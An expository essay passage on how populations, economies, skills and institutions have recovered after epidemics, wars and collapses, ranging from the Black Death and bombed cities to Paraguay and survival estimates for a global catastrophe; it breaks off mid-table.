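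The Maya of Central America and southern Mexico are his main example of a slow decline. Between about 750 and 1050, people abandoned some cities and the death rate rose by 10–15%, but other areas flourished, and writing, trade and city life lasted until after the Spanish arrived. Bones from one southern area support part of this picture. *Profiling the diets of Classic Maya communities living in Southeastern Petén* found that people there kept eating as much maize as before, perhaps more, while diets changed in many other regions.

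A slow decline can still empty a region. If births and deaths were each 35 per 1,000 people a year, a lasting 10% rise in the death rate would halve the population in about 200 years, without any single year that looked like a catastrophe. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* describes widespread abandonment and depopulation in the southern lowlands, where the large cities stood, while some states in the drier north grew. Koch and colleagues note that some former Maya cities and farmland were still empty or lightly used when Europeans arrived. The Maya decline was mild compared with the conquest, but parts of the region had not recovered after five centuries.

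Kemp's evidence on living standards has a similar limit. Richer graves and healthier skeletons can show that the people who remained lived better, but they don't measure how many people died early or never had children.

Kemp's argument helps explain why conquest did such lasting damage. When a state broke down from within, its subjects often became free to move and to keep what they grew, whereas conquerors usually kept the existing taxes and forced labor and added to them. Kemp holds that the people of Easter Island lived sustainably until colonialism and disease struck in the nineteenth century. By 1877 only 111 of them were left. He rejects the popular account that they had destroyed their own environment and, as a result, their society.

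Kemp nevertheless expects a future global collapse to be worse than past ones, because people now depend on systems that only large organizations can run. When New York lost power in 1977, looting and arson spread within hours. A power failure in 1877 would have affected few residents. Kemp admits that hard economic times also contributed to the disorder, so the blackout is modest evidence for his point. A better reason is that most people today, unlike Sumerian farmers, don't know how to live off the land.

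He also points to weapons and to the links between economies. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell, and nobody fully accounted for its nuclear material afterwards. Its collapse did not lead to nuclear war, but it shows that a state's most dangerous weapons can outlast it. Close links between economies help when one region has a bad harvest, but they also let failures spread. If a collapse reached every region, no cities would keep growing as those in the Middle East did after Rome fell.

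### Societies missing from the record

Societies that vanished leave fewer records than those that recovered, so a list of known cases will probably make recovery look more common than it was. The database behind the medieval city figures includes only places that had, or might have had, 5,000 inhabitants at some point between 800 and 1850, so it omits Roman towns that disappeared for good before 800. The Mexican settlement data begin in 1548, a generation after the first smallpox epidemic, and omit any community that had disappeared by then. The Taíno of Hispaniola had nearly disappeared by the middle of the sixteenth century, and estimates of the island's original population range from 60,000 to 8 million.

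Riris and colleagues' finding that prehistoric populations with more frequent downturns recovered better also depends on which populations survived. A region can have a fifth downturn only if people lived through the first four or resettled it afterwards. Places that emptied early and stayed empty would add few downturns to the count, so part of the apparent benefit of repeated shocks may come from leaving out the populations the shocks destroyed.

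Archaeologists can still find the remains of some societies that disappeared. *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia* describes an airborne laser survey of the ground beneath the forest. Researchers had previously found such earthworks almost only where people had cleared the trees. The survey suggests that this area holds as many earthworks as earlier estimates gave for all of Amazonia, and that between 1.25 and 3 million people lived there around 100–300 CE.

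Written records are also biased because officials and aristocrats, who had the most to lose when a state fell, wrote most of them. Their accounts probably exaggerate how much most people suffered in the collapses we know about. This exaggeration doesn't correct for the societies we don't know about, so historical cases can show what helps or hinders recovery, but not how often societies recover.

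## How economic output recovers after epidemics and wars

Studies of economic recovery usually start from a growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In this model, a country's output depends on its capital (buildings, machines and other lasting equipment), its labor and its productivity. Productivity covers whatever else affects how much people can make, such as technology, skills and institutions. The usual formula is:

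**Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)**

Here Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital, L is labor, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about one third in many modern economies.

Suppose a war destroys half the capital but spares the workers. Output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or 79%, of its old level. It falls by much less than half because each surviving machine has twice as many workers available to run it and produces 59% more than before (0.79 divided by 0.5). Owners therefore earn more on each surviving machine, and building a new factory pays better than before the war.

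If an epidemic kills half the population and leaves the capital stock intact, total output falls to 0.5^(2/3), or about 63%, of its previous level. But only half as many people share it, so output per head rises by about 26%.

| Loss | Total output | Output per head | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the capital | −21% | −21% | +59% |
| Half the people | −37% | +26% | −37% |
| Half of both | −50% | No change | No change |

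The speed of recovery depends on how much people invest. In an economy with an output of 100 and capital of 300, where 5% of the capital wears out each year, investing 15% of output keeps the capital stock steady. If a war destroys half the capital, 7.5 wears out in the first year, while 15% of the reduced output pays for 11.9 of new capital. The stock grows, but the economy needs about 19 years to make up half its lost output. If high returns on the scarce capital raise investment to 25% of output, the economy makes up the entire loss in about 13 years. Investing that much requires people who can afford to save, or willing lenders, and some confidence that the war won't start again.

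The survivors of an epidemic might not keep their 26% gain. They have more machines per worker than are worth maintaining, so they let some wear out without replacing them. With the same figures as before, half the gain disappears in about 23 years, even if the population stays small. Farmland doesn't wear out this way, so in a farming society the gain can last until the population grows back.

### Wages and incomes after the Black Death

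If land and capital together earned a third of income in medieval Europe, the loss of 40% of the population should have cut total output by about 29% and raised output per head by about 19%.

In England, money wages jumped after the plague, but so did prices, and a day's pay did not clearly buy more than before until the 1370s. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but employers short of workers often broke the law. By the mid-fifteenth century, a day's pay bought an English laborer roughly twice as much as before the plague. Income per head rose less, perhaps by two fifths, partly because landlords lost rent and laborers could afford to work fewer days.

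The labor shortage after the plague helped workers most where they could change employers. In their review of the plague's economic effects, Jedwab and colleagues associate the plague with the decline of serfdom in western Europe. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later bound peasants more tightly to their estates, which kept them from bargaining for better terms.

In much of southern and central Europe, wages fell back in the sixteenth century as the population regrew, as Malthus's argument predicts. Wages in London and the Low Countries stayed much closer to their fifteenth-century level. Voigtländer and Voth trace part of the difference to farming. Landowners in the northwest turned empty grain fields into pasture and hired young women as live-in servants to tend the animals. These women had to stay single to keep their jobs, so they married later and had fewer children, which slowed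 the return of cheap labor. Other historians give more weight to Atlantic trade and the growth of cities, which raised the demand for workers. If these historians are right, the plague's own effect on wages may have been temporary in the northwest too.

In some places, survivors did not gain even at first. Spain had so few people that land was already plentiful, and losing more of them shrank its towns and trade. Income per head appears to have fallen. In Egypt, farming depended on canals and dikes that needed constant work. When the plague killed the people who maintained them, the irrigation system decayed and farmland lost much of its value. A modern power grid is more like Egypt's canals than an English field because it needs skilled people to keep it working. The rise in English wages is therefore an unreliable guide to what survivors of a modern epidemic would earn.

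### Bombed cities and districts

World War II tests the other half of the model, because bombing destroyed a much larger share of buildings than of people. Allied bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and two thirds of their productive capacity. They killed about 300,000 people and left 40% of the cities' population homeless.

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, measured the share of Japan's population living in each of 303 cities and estimated how much of the change that bombing caused between 1940 and 1947 later reversed. By 1960, the typical city had regained all of its lost share. When they also accounted for how fast each city had been growing before the war, they estimated that the typical city had regained about three quarters of its lost share by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

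Much of this recovery came from people returning home. In the cities where bombing killed anyone, it killed only 1% of residents on average, and far more had fled. But the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, so returning residents alone could not have restored either city. Fear of radiation also gave outsiders a reason to stay away. Yet both cities returned to their prewar growth paths, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer than other cities. Even Hiroshima's center, which the bomb had completely destroyed, was again the densest part of the city within five years.

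Government reconstruction spending explains little of this. The populations of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96% from 1947 to 1960, and Davis and Weinstein attribute less than one percentage point of that growth to reconstruction spending. They argue that a good harbor or a broad plain still attracts people after a city's buildings are destroyed.

German cities recovered less completely. *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2003) applied the same method to 103 cities. The war had destroyed an average of 40% of homes in the larger cities. By 1963, West German cities had made up about half of their lost population share. East German cities had made up none of theirs by 1964, although the estimate rests on only 21 cities.

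West Germany built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961, almost three times as many per person as East Germany, and aimed to restore its big cities. East Germany put more effort into new industrial towns and did not prioritize rebuilding bombed city centers outside East Berlin. The border also cut East German cities off from their old western markets. A bombed city could therefore fail to regain its former place because planners had sent workers and materials elsewhere, even while national output was rising.

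A lack of housing also held back industry in West Germany. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, found that bombed cities had too few homes for the workers they needed, so factories stood partly idle. The growth model misses this problem because it adds all capital together, even though a surviving factory is of little use if its workers have nowhere to live nearby.

Japan and Germany were industrial countries before the war, and both had educated workforces. In a poorer country, bombing might instead create a poverty trap, in which people have too little income to save enough to replace what they lost. Below some level of income, high returns on capital would not help, because nobody nearby could afford to invest. A bombed region would stay poor permanently unless workers could leave or money came in from outside.

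Vietnam was a good place to look for a poverty trap because it was already one of the world's poorest countries when American forces dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs and other munitions on Indochina as they had in World War II. In Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 districts using American military records.

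Generals choose targets for reasons that may also affect later growth, so simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could mislead. Miguel and Roland instead used each district's distance from the old border between North and South Vietnam, which diplomats had set at the 17th parallel in 1954. The heaviest bombing later fell near that border. They estimated that an average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. The overall poverty rate was 41%. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster, and the gap had closed by 2002. *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”* (Miguel and Roland, 2023) corrected an error in the data, which changed the estimates only modestly.

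The Vietnamese state invested extra money in heavily bombed regions, so their recovery doesn't show what would have happened without help. In neighboring Laos, American bombing over the same years seems to have done lasting harm. According to *Collateral Damage* (2024), more heavily bombed regions were still less developed almost fifty years later. An increase in bombing of one standard deviation, a typical difference between places, was associated with 7.1% lower output per person. Unexploded bombs, which make land dangerous to farm and build on, are one plausible reason. This contrast makes it hard to treat Vietnam's recovery as typical of poor countries.

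Comparing districts also can't show how much poorer the war made the country as a whole. If the war had left every district half as rich as it would otherwise have been, Miguel and Roland would have found no effect. In 2005, income per head, adjusted for prices, was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland take this gap as a hint that the war made Vietnam poorer, but note that the countries also differed in institutions and policies.

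### Output after wars and financial crises

Comparisons between countries can pick up losses that a whole nation shares. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, collected data on output for 36 countries and on consumer spending for 24. They found 152 crises in which output per person fell by at least 10%, and 95 in which consumer spending per person did. The average fall was 21–22% and took about three and a half years to reach the bottom. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the same title gives some of the worst cases, including falls in output per person of 29% in the United States between 1929 and 1933 and 41% in France between 1939 and 1944.

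Barro and Ursúa's figure of three and a half years covers only the time economies took to fall, not the time they took to recover. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, used over a century of data from 24 countries to separate the temporary part of each fall from the permanent part. They found that countries later made up roughly half of the drop in consumption. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that consumption in the average disaster took six years to reach its lowest point, down by about 30%, and eventually ended up about 15% below where it would otherwise have been.

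Cerra and Saxena (2008) were even more pessimistic about financial crises. In *Growth Dynamics*, which covers a large set of rich and poor countries, they found that output did not rebound significantly after financial crises but partly rebounded after civil wars. The economist Chris Blattman, describing their graphs, called the rebound after civil wars rapid and substantial. At first sight, this fits the growth model, because a civil war destroys capital that people can rebuild, while a banking crisis may reduce lending and investment long after the panic is over.

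*Growth Dynamics* (Mueller 2012), a comment on the original paper, weakened this contrast by showing that Cerra and Saxena had coded civil wars in a way that misrepresented their effects. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis they had studied. *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, by Teulings and Zubanov, supported the result for banking crises. It used a different method on 99 countries and found that the average banking crisis reduced output by about 10%, with little sign of recovery.

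Some of the apparent lasting loss after financial crises may not be real. Cerra and Saxena also found that people had been too optimistic about growth before these crises. If a boom lifts output above what the economy can sustain, projecting the boom forward sets a standard that the country would have missed even without a crisis. This is less of a problem for wars that begin for reasons unrelated to the economy.

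*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), one of the two most detailed studies of how wars affect output, uses data on 60 economies since 1870 and separates countries where fighting took place from those that only sent troops. It estimates that when a war on a country's own soil causes casualties (dead, wounded, missing and captured) equal to 2% of its prewar population, total output is almost 10% below its prewar trend after about four years and 5% below after eight. Output returns to the trend about 12 years after the war began, although half of all wars last no more than two years. Countries that fought only abroad lost no output on average.

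In a 2024 draft, Federle and colleagues had estimated that output fell by about 30%, so the estimated loss appears to depend heavily on which wars researchers include and how they scale them. The figures also come from wars that left most people unharmed, so applying them to a catastrophe that kills half the population would be little better than guessing.

Destroyed capital seems to account for only a small part of the loss. Federle and colleagues found that the capital stock fell by a little over 4% within eight years, which lowers output by about 1.4% if capital's share is one third. Workers also died, fled or joined the army, and productivity fell sharply as soon as the war began. The fall in productivity matters for recovery because high returns encourage people to replace machines but don't necessarily restore productivity. In the growth model, a permanent 10% fall in productivity eventually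 lowers output by about 15%, since a less productive economy also supports less capital.

The second paper, *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), finds a slower recovery. It covers 194 countries from 1946 to 2024, including 170 outbreaks of conflict, and compares each country that entered a conflict with countries that had been at peace for years. Output was about 3% lower in the first year, 7% lower after five years and 11% lower after ten. These losses are roughly half as large as those Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) estimated with another method. The averages include fairly small conflicts, and losses were about twice as large when the paper counted only conflicts with at least 100 battle deaths per million people.

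They then looked at 158 cases in which fighting stopped. If peace held for at least five years, output grew by about 3.8% more over that time than in comparison countries, enough to recover about half of the typical wartime loss. Some countries did much better or worse. If fighting resumed within five years, output did not recover at all.

These recoveries are evidence against the simple model, which predicts that scarce capital will set off an investment boom. Employment rose as soldiers and refugees went back to work, but there was no investment boom, and capital and productivity grew no faster than in countries that had been at peace. Data on about five million firms in 53 countries showed a similar pattern near former battle sites. Surviving firms hired modestly more people, but their capital stayed low, particularly if they had trouble borrowing. High potential returns did not attract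 enough investment, probably because lenders and owners feared more fighting. Countries seem closer to the example in which investment stayed at 15% of output than to the one in which it rose to 25%.

Federle and colleagues found that output returned fully to trend in about 12 years, but Balima and colleagues found losses still growing after ten. The choice of countries may explain part of the difference. Federle and colleagues studied 60 economies that produce about nine tenths of the world's output, while Balima and colleagues included many small and poor states with recurring civil wars. Balima and colleagues found that losses last longer after civil wars than after wars between states. The studies also measured recovery differently. Federle and colleagues compared each country with its own earlier trend, so a worldwide boom would count toward its recovery. Balima and colleagues compared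 each country with others in the same years, which would share in the boom.

### Old levels and old trends

Much of the wider disagreement also comes from measuring recovery in different ways. A growing economy can regain its old level of output (level recovery) without closing any of the gap to its old trend (trend recovery). If output stays permanently a share d below a trend that grows at rate g, it regains its old level after ln(1/(1 − d))/g years, the same formula as for a population.

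| Permanent loss compared with trend | Growth of 0.2% a year | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 20% | 112 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 347 years | 35 years | 17 years |

In an early version of their paper, Cerra and Saxena concluded that countries on average never regain the trend output they lose in crises and wars. This conclusion is compatible with nearly all of those countries becoming richer than they were before within a decade or so.

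In their study of bombed Japanese cities, Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population, which could have returned to normal even if the country had stayed poor. Japan's income per head fell by about half around the end of the war, regained its prewar peak in the mid-1950s and was well above the prewar trend by the mid-1960s. But Japan's rapid growth relied partly on undamaged countries, which supplied technology and bought its exports.

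Some findings still differ after accounting for how recovery was measured. Brakman and colleagues used the same measure for East and West German cities and got different results, and Vietnamese districts recovered from bombing while Laotian regions apparently did not. These differences probably depend on what people did after the war, including where they built homes, who paid for repairs and whether anyone cleared the bombs.

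A permanent shortfall in output may matter less for the long-run future than it sounds. An economy 15% below a trend that rises by 2% a year reaches each level of output about eight years late. If growth continues and the delay does not change where civilization ends up, even an eighty-year delay is a tiny part of a future that could last for millions of years. Failing to regain the old trend therefore does little to lower the recovery probability, R.

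A fall in the growth rate would matter much more. An economy that loses half its output and then grows at 2% a year regains its old level in 35 years. At 0.2%, which is closer to the rate in most farming societies, it takes almost 350. All the wars in these studies left most of the world's engineers, laboratories and factories intact, so damaged countries could keep growing by using knowledge that others had preserved or newly discovered. After a catastrophe that struck every country, growth would depend on how much of that knowledge the survivors still had and could use.

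## How long lost skills and institutions take to replace

Germany lost scientists and laboratories in two separate events, so researchers can compare how long each loss lasted. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars and political opponents from the universities, and from 1942 Allied bombers destroyed many of the buildings where the remaining scholars worked. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria through both events.

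Comparing strong departments with weak ones would normally reveal little, because a successful department attracts both good scientists and money for buildings. Neither of these shocks depended on how promising a department was. Departments lost scholars who were Jewish or politically suspect, so some lost nobody and others lost more than half their staff. Bombers mostly aimed at whole city districts, so the laboratories they hit were largely a matter of chance.

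Waldinger found that losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

By 1980 almost everyone dismissed in 1933 would have retired anyway, so the lasting gap must have come from whom the departments hired later. Losing star scientists did by far the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. The University of Göttingen lost the physicist Max Born and the mathematician Emmy Noether in 1933. Young physicists then had less reason to work there, and each one who went elsewhere left the next with even less reason to come.

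This explanation also means the gap between departments may overstate the lasting damage to German science. A physicist who chose Munich over Göttingen lowered Göttingen's output and raised Munich's. Many dismissed scholars also kept working in Britain or America, so the world lost much less than Germany did.

Physical capital isn't always easy to replace, either. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialized equipment produced substantially less research, and that the reduction persisted. An instrument that a research group has spent years adjusting is harder to replace than a lecture hall, because some of the group's skill is built into it.

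### Rare skills and broken teams

Whether a skill survives a catastrophe depends heavily on how many people have it. If each person has a 90% chance of dying, independently of everyone else, a skill that only ten people have has a 35% chance of disappearing (0.9¹⁰). For a skill that a hundred people have, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. The real risk would be higher, since specialists often live in the same city or work in the same building and could die together. A small field, such as AI safety research, is more likely to disappear than nursing or carpentry.

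A catastrophe breaks up teams more easily than it eliminates skills. If a chemical plant needs ten different specialists and half of all people die, the chance that all ten survive is about 1 in 1,000. But if there were 1,000 such plants, about 500 people in each specialty would still be alive, enough to run 500 plants. They would have to find one another and move at about the same time. The first specialist to reach an empty plant can do nothing until the other nine arrive, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. If a government or large company still existed, it could solve this problem by moving all ten together.

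A profession can recover quickly if some of its teachers survive. If every skilled person trains five others each decade, and they do the same, a profession that has lost 90% of its members regains its old size in about 13 years. A population growing by 1% a year would take about 230 years to recover from the same proportional loss. The calculation assumes plenty of students and enough food to support them, so it fits a catastrophe that removes most of a profession but spares most other people. The result also suggests that when a loss of skilled people still has effects after fifty years, training time is probably not the main reason.

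### Russian cities after the Holocaust

German forces and their collaborators murdered about a million Jewish residents of the Soviet Union. Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson (2011), in *Social Structure and Development*, found that the Russian cities where the Holocaust was most severe grew less over the following decades. Their data covered 278 cities, 76 of which the Germans had occupied. They estimated the severity in each occupied city from the Jewish share of its population in 1939, and used unoccupied cities with Jewish residents as a comparison, in case cities where Jews lived would have grown differently anyway.

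Jews were a small part of the population but a large part of the middle class. About 67% of working Jews in Russia held white-collar jobs, compared with 15% of other people. In the six occupied provinces with the largest Jewish shares, Jews made up 0.9% of the population but 10% of white-collar health workers and 68% of health professionals in independent practice.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that by 1989 the average occupied city was about 14% smaller than it would have been without the occupation. Jews had made up 2% of its residents, so their murder can't by itself account for such a large gap. The estimates also imply that the gap grew over time, from about 8% in 1959 to 10% in 1970.

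The size of this effect is doubtful. When the researchers compared only occupied cities, it shrank to about a third. They also estimated in their main model that occupation itself made cities about 15% larger, which would cancel out the loss in the average occupied city. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it would be surprising if a brutal occupation made cities grow. The evidence that occupied cities with larger Jewish communities fell behind those with smaller ones is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 14% figure.

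Data for whole provinces show a similar pattern. Where Jews had made up one percentage point more of the core middle class (people in trade, education, health care, crafts and the independent professions), the middle class was about 5% smaller in 1989. Harder-hit provinces also voted more heavily in 1991 to preserve the Soviet Union, which Acemoglu and colleagues interpret as opposition to reform, and had lower wages in 2002. However, only 11 of the 48 provinces had been occupied, so a few unusual ones could affect these results.

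Soviet planning may explain why the gap widened. Planners based each year's allocation largely on what a place already had, so a city that had lost its doctors, traders and teachers might receive fewer clinics and offices, and then attract fewer professionals. In a market economy, high fees might have drawn new doctors to such a city. Local officials also usually came from the middle class, so its loss could have left a city with less capable or less reform-minded leaders. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply outside the Soviet Union, and that an unmeasured factor could explain the association.

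They suggest that losing a particular group may do more lasting harm than losing the same number of people at random. That could be why they found persistent effects when studies of bombing in Japan and Vietnam did not. They cite Spain's 1609 expulsion of 120,000 Moriscos, the descendants of Muslim converts to Christianity. The areas where the Moriscos had lived were still more dependent on farming 178 years later.

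### Paraguay after the War of the Triple Alliance

Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870 and may have lost a larger share of its population than any other country in a modern war. Estimates of the share who died range from 9% to 87%, and the most widely accepted are between 60% and 70%. A census by the victorious armies counted 106,254 women and 28,746 men, or 3.7 women for every man.

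The numbers of men and women in Paraguay evened out fairly quickly, because about as many boys as girls were born after the war. There were 1.39 women per man in 1886 and 1.16 in 1899. In *Country of Women?*, Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues (2022) asked whether family life, education and work also returned to normal. They compared Paraguay with nearby districts across the border. They also compared places in Paraguay near the armies' routes with places farther away. More men had died near the routes, partly because the army recruited as it marched.

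Baptism records show that births outside marriage were 7 percentage points more common in Paraguay than in neighboring Argentine districts before the war, and that the gap grew by another 15 points in the decade after it. There were so few men that many women who wanted children could not find a husband.

Education changed too. In 1887, a town on a march route typically had one female teacher for every two male ones, while a town 20 kilometers away had one for every five. Girls also made up more of the pupils near the routes, even though these children had been born after the war. Historians have suggested that Paraguayans wanted educated mothers because so few fathers were left to teach the next generation. No comparable school figures exist from before the war, so the towns may already have differed.

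Alix-Garcia and colleagues found related differences a century later. In censuses from the 1970s to the 2000s, women near the old routes were more likely to have finished primary school, have a job and be raising a child without a spouse. People there were also less likely to believe that men have a greater right to jobs when work is scarce. The researchers think parents passed these attitudes on to their children.

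The war also had lasting effects that harmed women. Boggiano (2020), in *Long-Term Effects of the Paraguayan War (1864–1870)*, found that violence by intimate partners was still 5.54% above average in the municipalities the war had affected most. She measured exposure by distance to military camps. Because this distance did not predict how few men were left, she concluded that the shortage of men was not the only cause.

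The evidence that the war had an unbroken effect on family life is weaker than the modern comparisons suggest. Paraguay's excess of births outside marriage had almost disappeared by the 1880s, and in the 1890s such births were less common there than across the border. If the war created a custom that parents handed down, it should have been visible in those years. Some historians also trace the independence of Paraguayan women to the Guaraní, the region's main Indigenous people, whose women did the farming and often headed households long before the war.

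### Serfdom after the Black Death

Mass death can also destroy institutions that hold people back. Before the Black Death, many peasants in western Europe were serfs, who owed their lord labor or payments and could not leave without his permission. After the plague, lords were short of workers, so a serf who ran away could find a new lord who offered land on better terms and asked no questions. Serfdom had largely disappeared from England by about 1500.

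In eastern Europe, lords tightened their hold on peasants instead. Poland restricted peasants' right to move in 1496. Russia's law code of 1649 removed the time limit for recovering runaways, and Russian serfdom lasted until 1861. The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why a shortage of workers could lead to either freedom or serfdom. Landowners short of workers offer better terms to attract peasants, but they also have more to gain from forcing their own peasants to stay. Which effect is stronger depends on whether landowners can act together and get the state to return runaways. The historian Robert Brenner made a similar argument about the balance of power between lords and peasants. In the east, towns were weaker, and the nobles were better organized and usually controlled the courts.

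The plague was probably not the main cause in the east, because the harshest laws came a century and a half or more after it, when landowners were also profiting from grain exports to the west. The case for its role in the west is stronger, although some English lords were already replacing labor duties with money rents before 1348. The contrast suggests that a shortage of workers after a modern catastrophe would improve survivors' position only if nobody could stop them from leaving.

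The economist Mancur Olson made a comparable argument about World War II. He thought peacetime societies accumulate cartels, lobbies and other groups that protect their members at everyone else's expense, and that Germany and Japan grew quickly after the war partly because defeat had broken up these groups. His theory might help explain why some destroyed economies overtook their old trends, but it is hard to test because both countries also received new constitutions, foreign aid and access to American markets.

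### Doubts about very long effects

Researchers who link a modern outcome to an event generations earlier can mistake a coincidence for a lasting effect if they treat neighboring towns as independent evidence. Neighboring towns tend to resemble one another in wealth, climate and customs, so fifty of them provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated towns would. In 2019, the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 such studies from leading journals, replacing the historical event in each with meaningless artificial data that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the artificial data often explained modern differences better than the real history did.

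The Paraguayan findings are open to this criticism because the armies followed a small number of routes through the most populous part of the country. Alix-Garcia and colleagues allowed for similarities between places up to 30 kilometers apart, and got similar results with limits of 15 and 50 kilometers. But eastern Paraguay is up to 580 kilometers long, and regional differences could extend much farther than 50 kilometers. The Russian study has a related weakness because most Jews lived in the west of the country, where the tsars had confined them. It compared cities within the same large districts and adjusted for latitude and longitude, which should reduce the problem. Waldinger's result is more secure because departments in the same city, and even in the same university, lost different shares of their scientists.

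None of these studies can show what would follow a worldwide loss of skilled people. Like the comparisons of bombed districts, they miss any loss that all places shared. A university or city can also recruit from outside, but not if every country has lost the same specialists. But a worldwide loss would leave no undamaged rivals to draw talent away, and that competition seems to be part of why German departments stayed behind for so long. The first years after a global catastrophe could be much worse than these cases suggest, even if the damage did not last as long.

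## Whether industrial civilization would return after a global collapse

Past societies recovered from plague, famine and war while other regions were undamaged. Hard-hit medieval cities drew migrants, and West Germany and Japan had foreign aid and export markets after World War II. A global collapse is the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power and governing systems at once for more than six months. It would leave nobody to send food, lend money or supply machines.

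Outside help can make industrialization much faster. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) gives the example of China, where the share of workers in farming fell from about 80% to 25% in 50 years because the country could copy technology that richer countries already used. Jehn estimates that the same change typically takes about 500 years without that advantage.

Past catastrophes were also much smaller. The worst killed at most a fifth of the world's people, according to A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the philosopher William MacAskill's writing on collapse. The Black Death killed about a tenth.

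A global collapse would also remove some obstacles to recovery. Survivors would not face conquerors from an intact continent, as Indigenous Americans did, or lose their young workers to richer neighbors, as Ireland did. But there is no historical precedent, so researchers have had to reason about whether anyone would survive, whether their descendants would rebuild industry, and how long that would take.

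### Whether anyone would survive

In a study funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a global collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She considered three catastrophes.

| Catastrophe | Survivors | Her judgment of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% die, with no damage to infrastructure or climate, as in a pandemic | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
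| 90% die, with major damage and severe cooling, as in a nuclear war | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% die, with major damage and severe cooling, as in a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

In each case the survivors would start with the food, fuel, medicine and tools the dead left behind. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) is a guide to rebuilding civilization, calls the time these supplies last the grace period. Rodriguez calculated that they would support billions of people for between several months and a year. If food and power systems failed with 4 billion people alive, she expected fighting over supplies to leave 10 to 100 million survivors. The supplies might last a population that small for a decade or more.

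After that, people would have to feed themselves. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez thought that at least a tenth of them could carry on. Others would have to learn, and they might not manage it. The more than 100 well-equipped explorers of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the knowledge that such explorers had lacked. Beginners with the handbook might still fail, but many groups would be trying at once, in places far milder than the Arctic.

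Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thought Rodriguez was too pessimistic about the first case. He commented on her study that a pandemic that killed half of all people would also halve the demand for food. Farming makes up only about 5% of the world economy, and the survivors could keep the better half of the farms, oil wells and power plants running. Another commenter replied that workers might refuse to come in while the disease was spreading, and that armies could not replace them. They disagree more about how frightened people would behave than about resources. If Shulman is right, industry would survive the pandemic and the recovery probability, R, would be close to 1.

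In the second case, the main threat is cold. In the climate models Rodriguez used, a war between the United States and Russia lowers temperatures by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10°C in the Southern for up to ten years. Other modelers expect much less cooling. Rodriguez thought farming would remain possible in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. Australia's farms normally produce about six times as many calories as Australians eat, and New Zealand's about four times as many as New Zealanders eat, according to the end notes to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. Rodriguez was much more confident that some people would survive the cold than about how many, and her estimate ranged from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions.

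If only 800,000 people survived, their groups might be too small to grow back without serious inbreeding. Rodriguez put the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic diversity to avoid this, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. If the survivors lived in scattered bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of the English county of Oxfordshire to find another. She expected many bands to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities within a generation, unless fear of disease or violence kept them apart. A group below the minimum could still recover. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of some inherited diseases.

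Her main argument against extinction is that every group would have to die out. Suppose the 800,000 survivors form 800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. The result is very different with fewer, larger groups.

| People per group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out, if each has a 99% chance |
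|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 92% |

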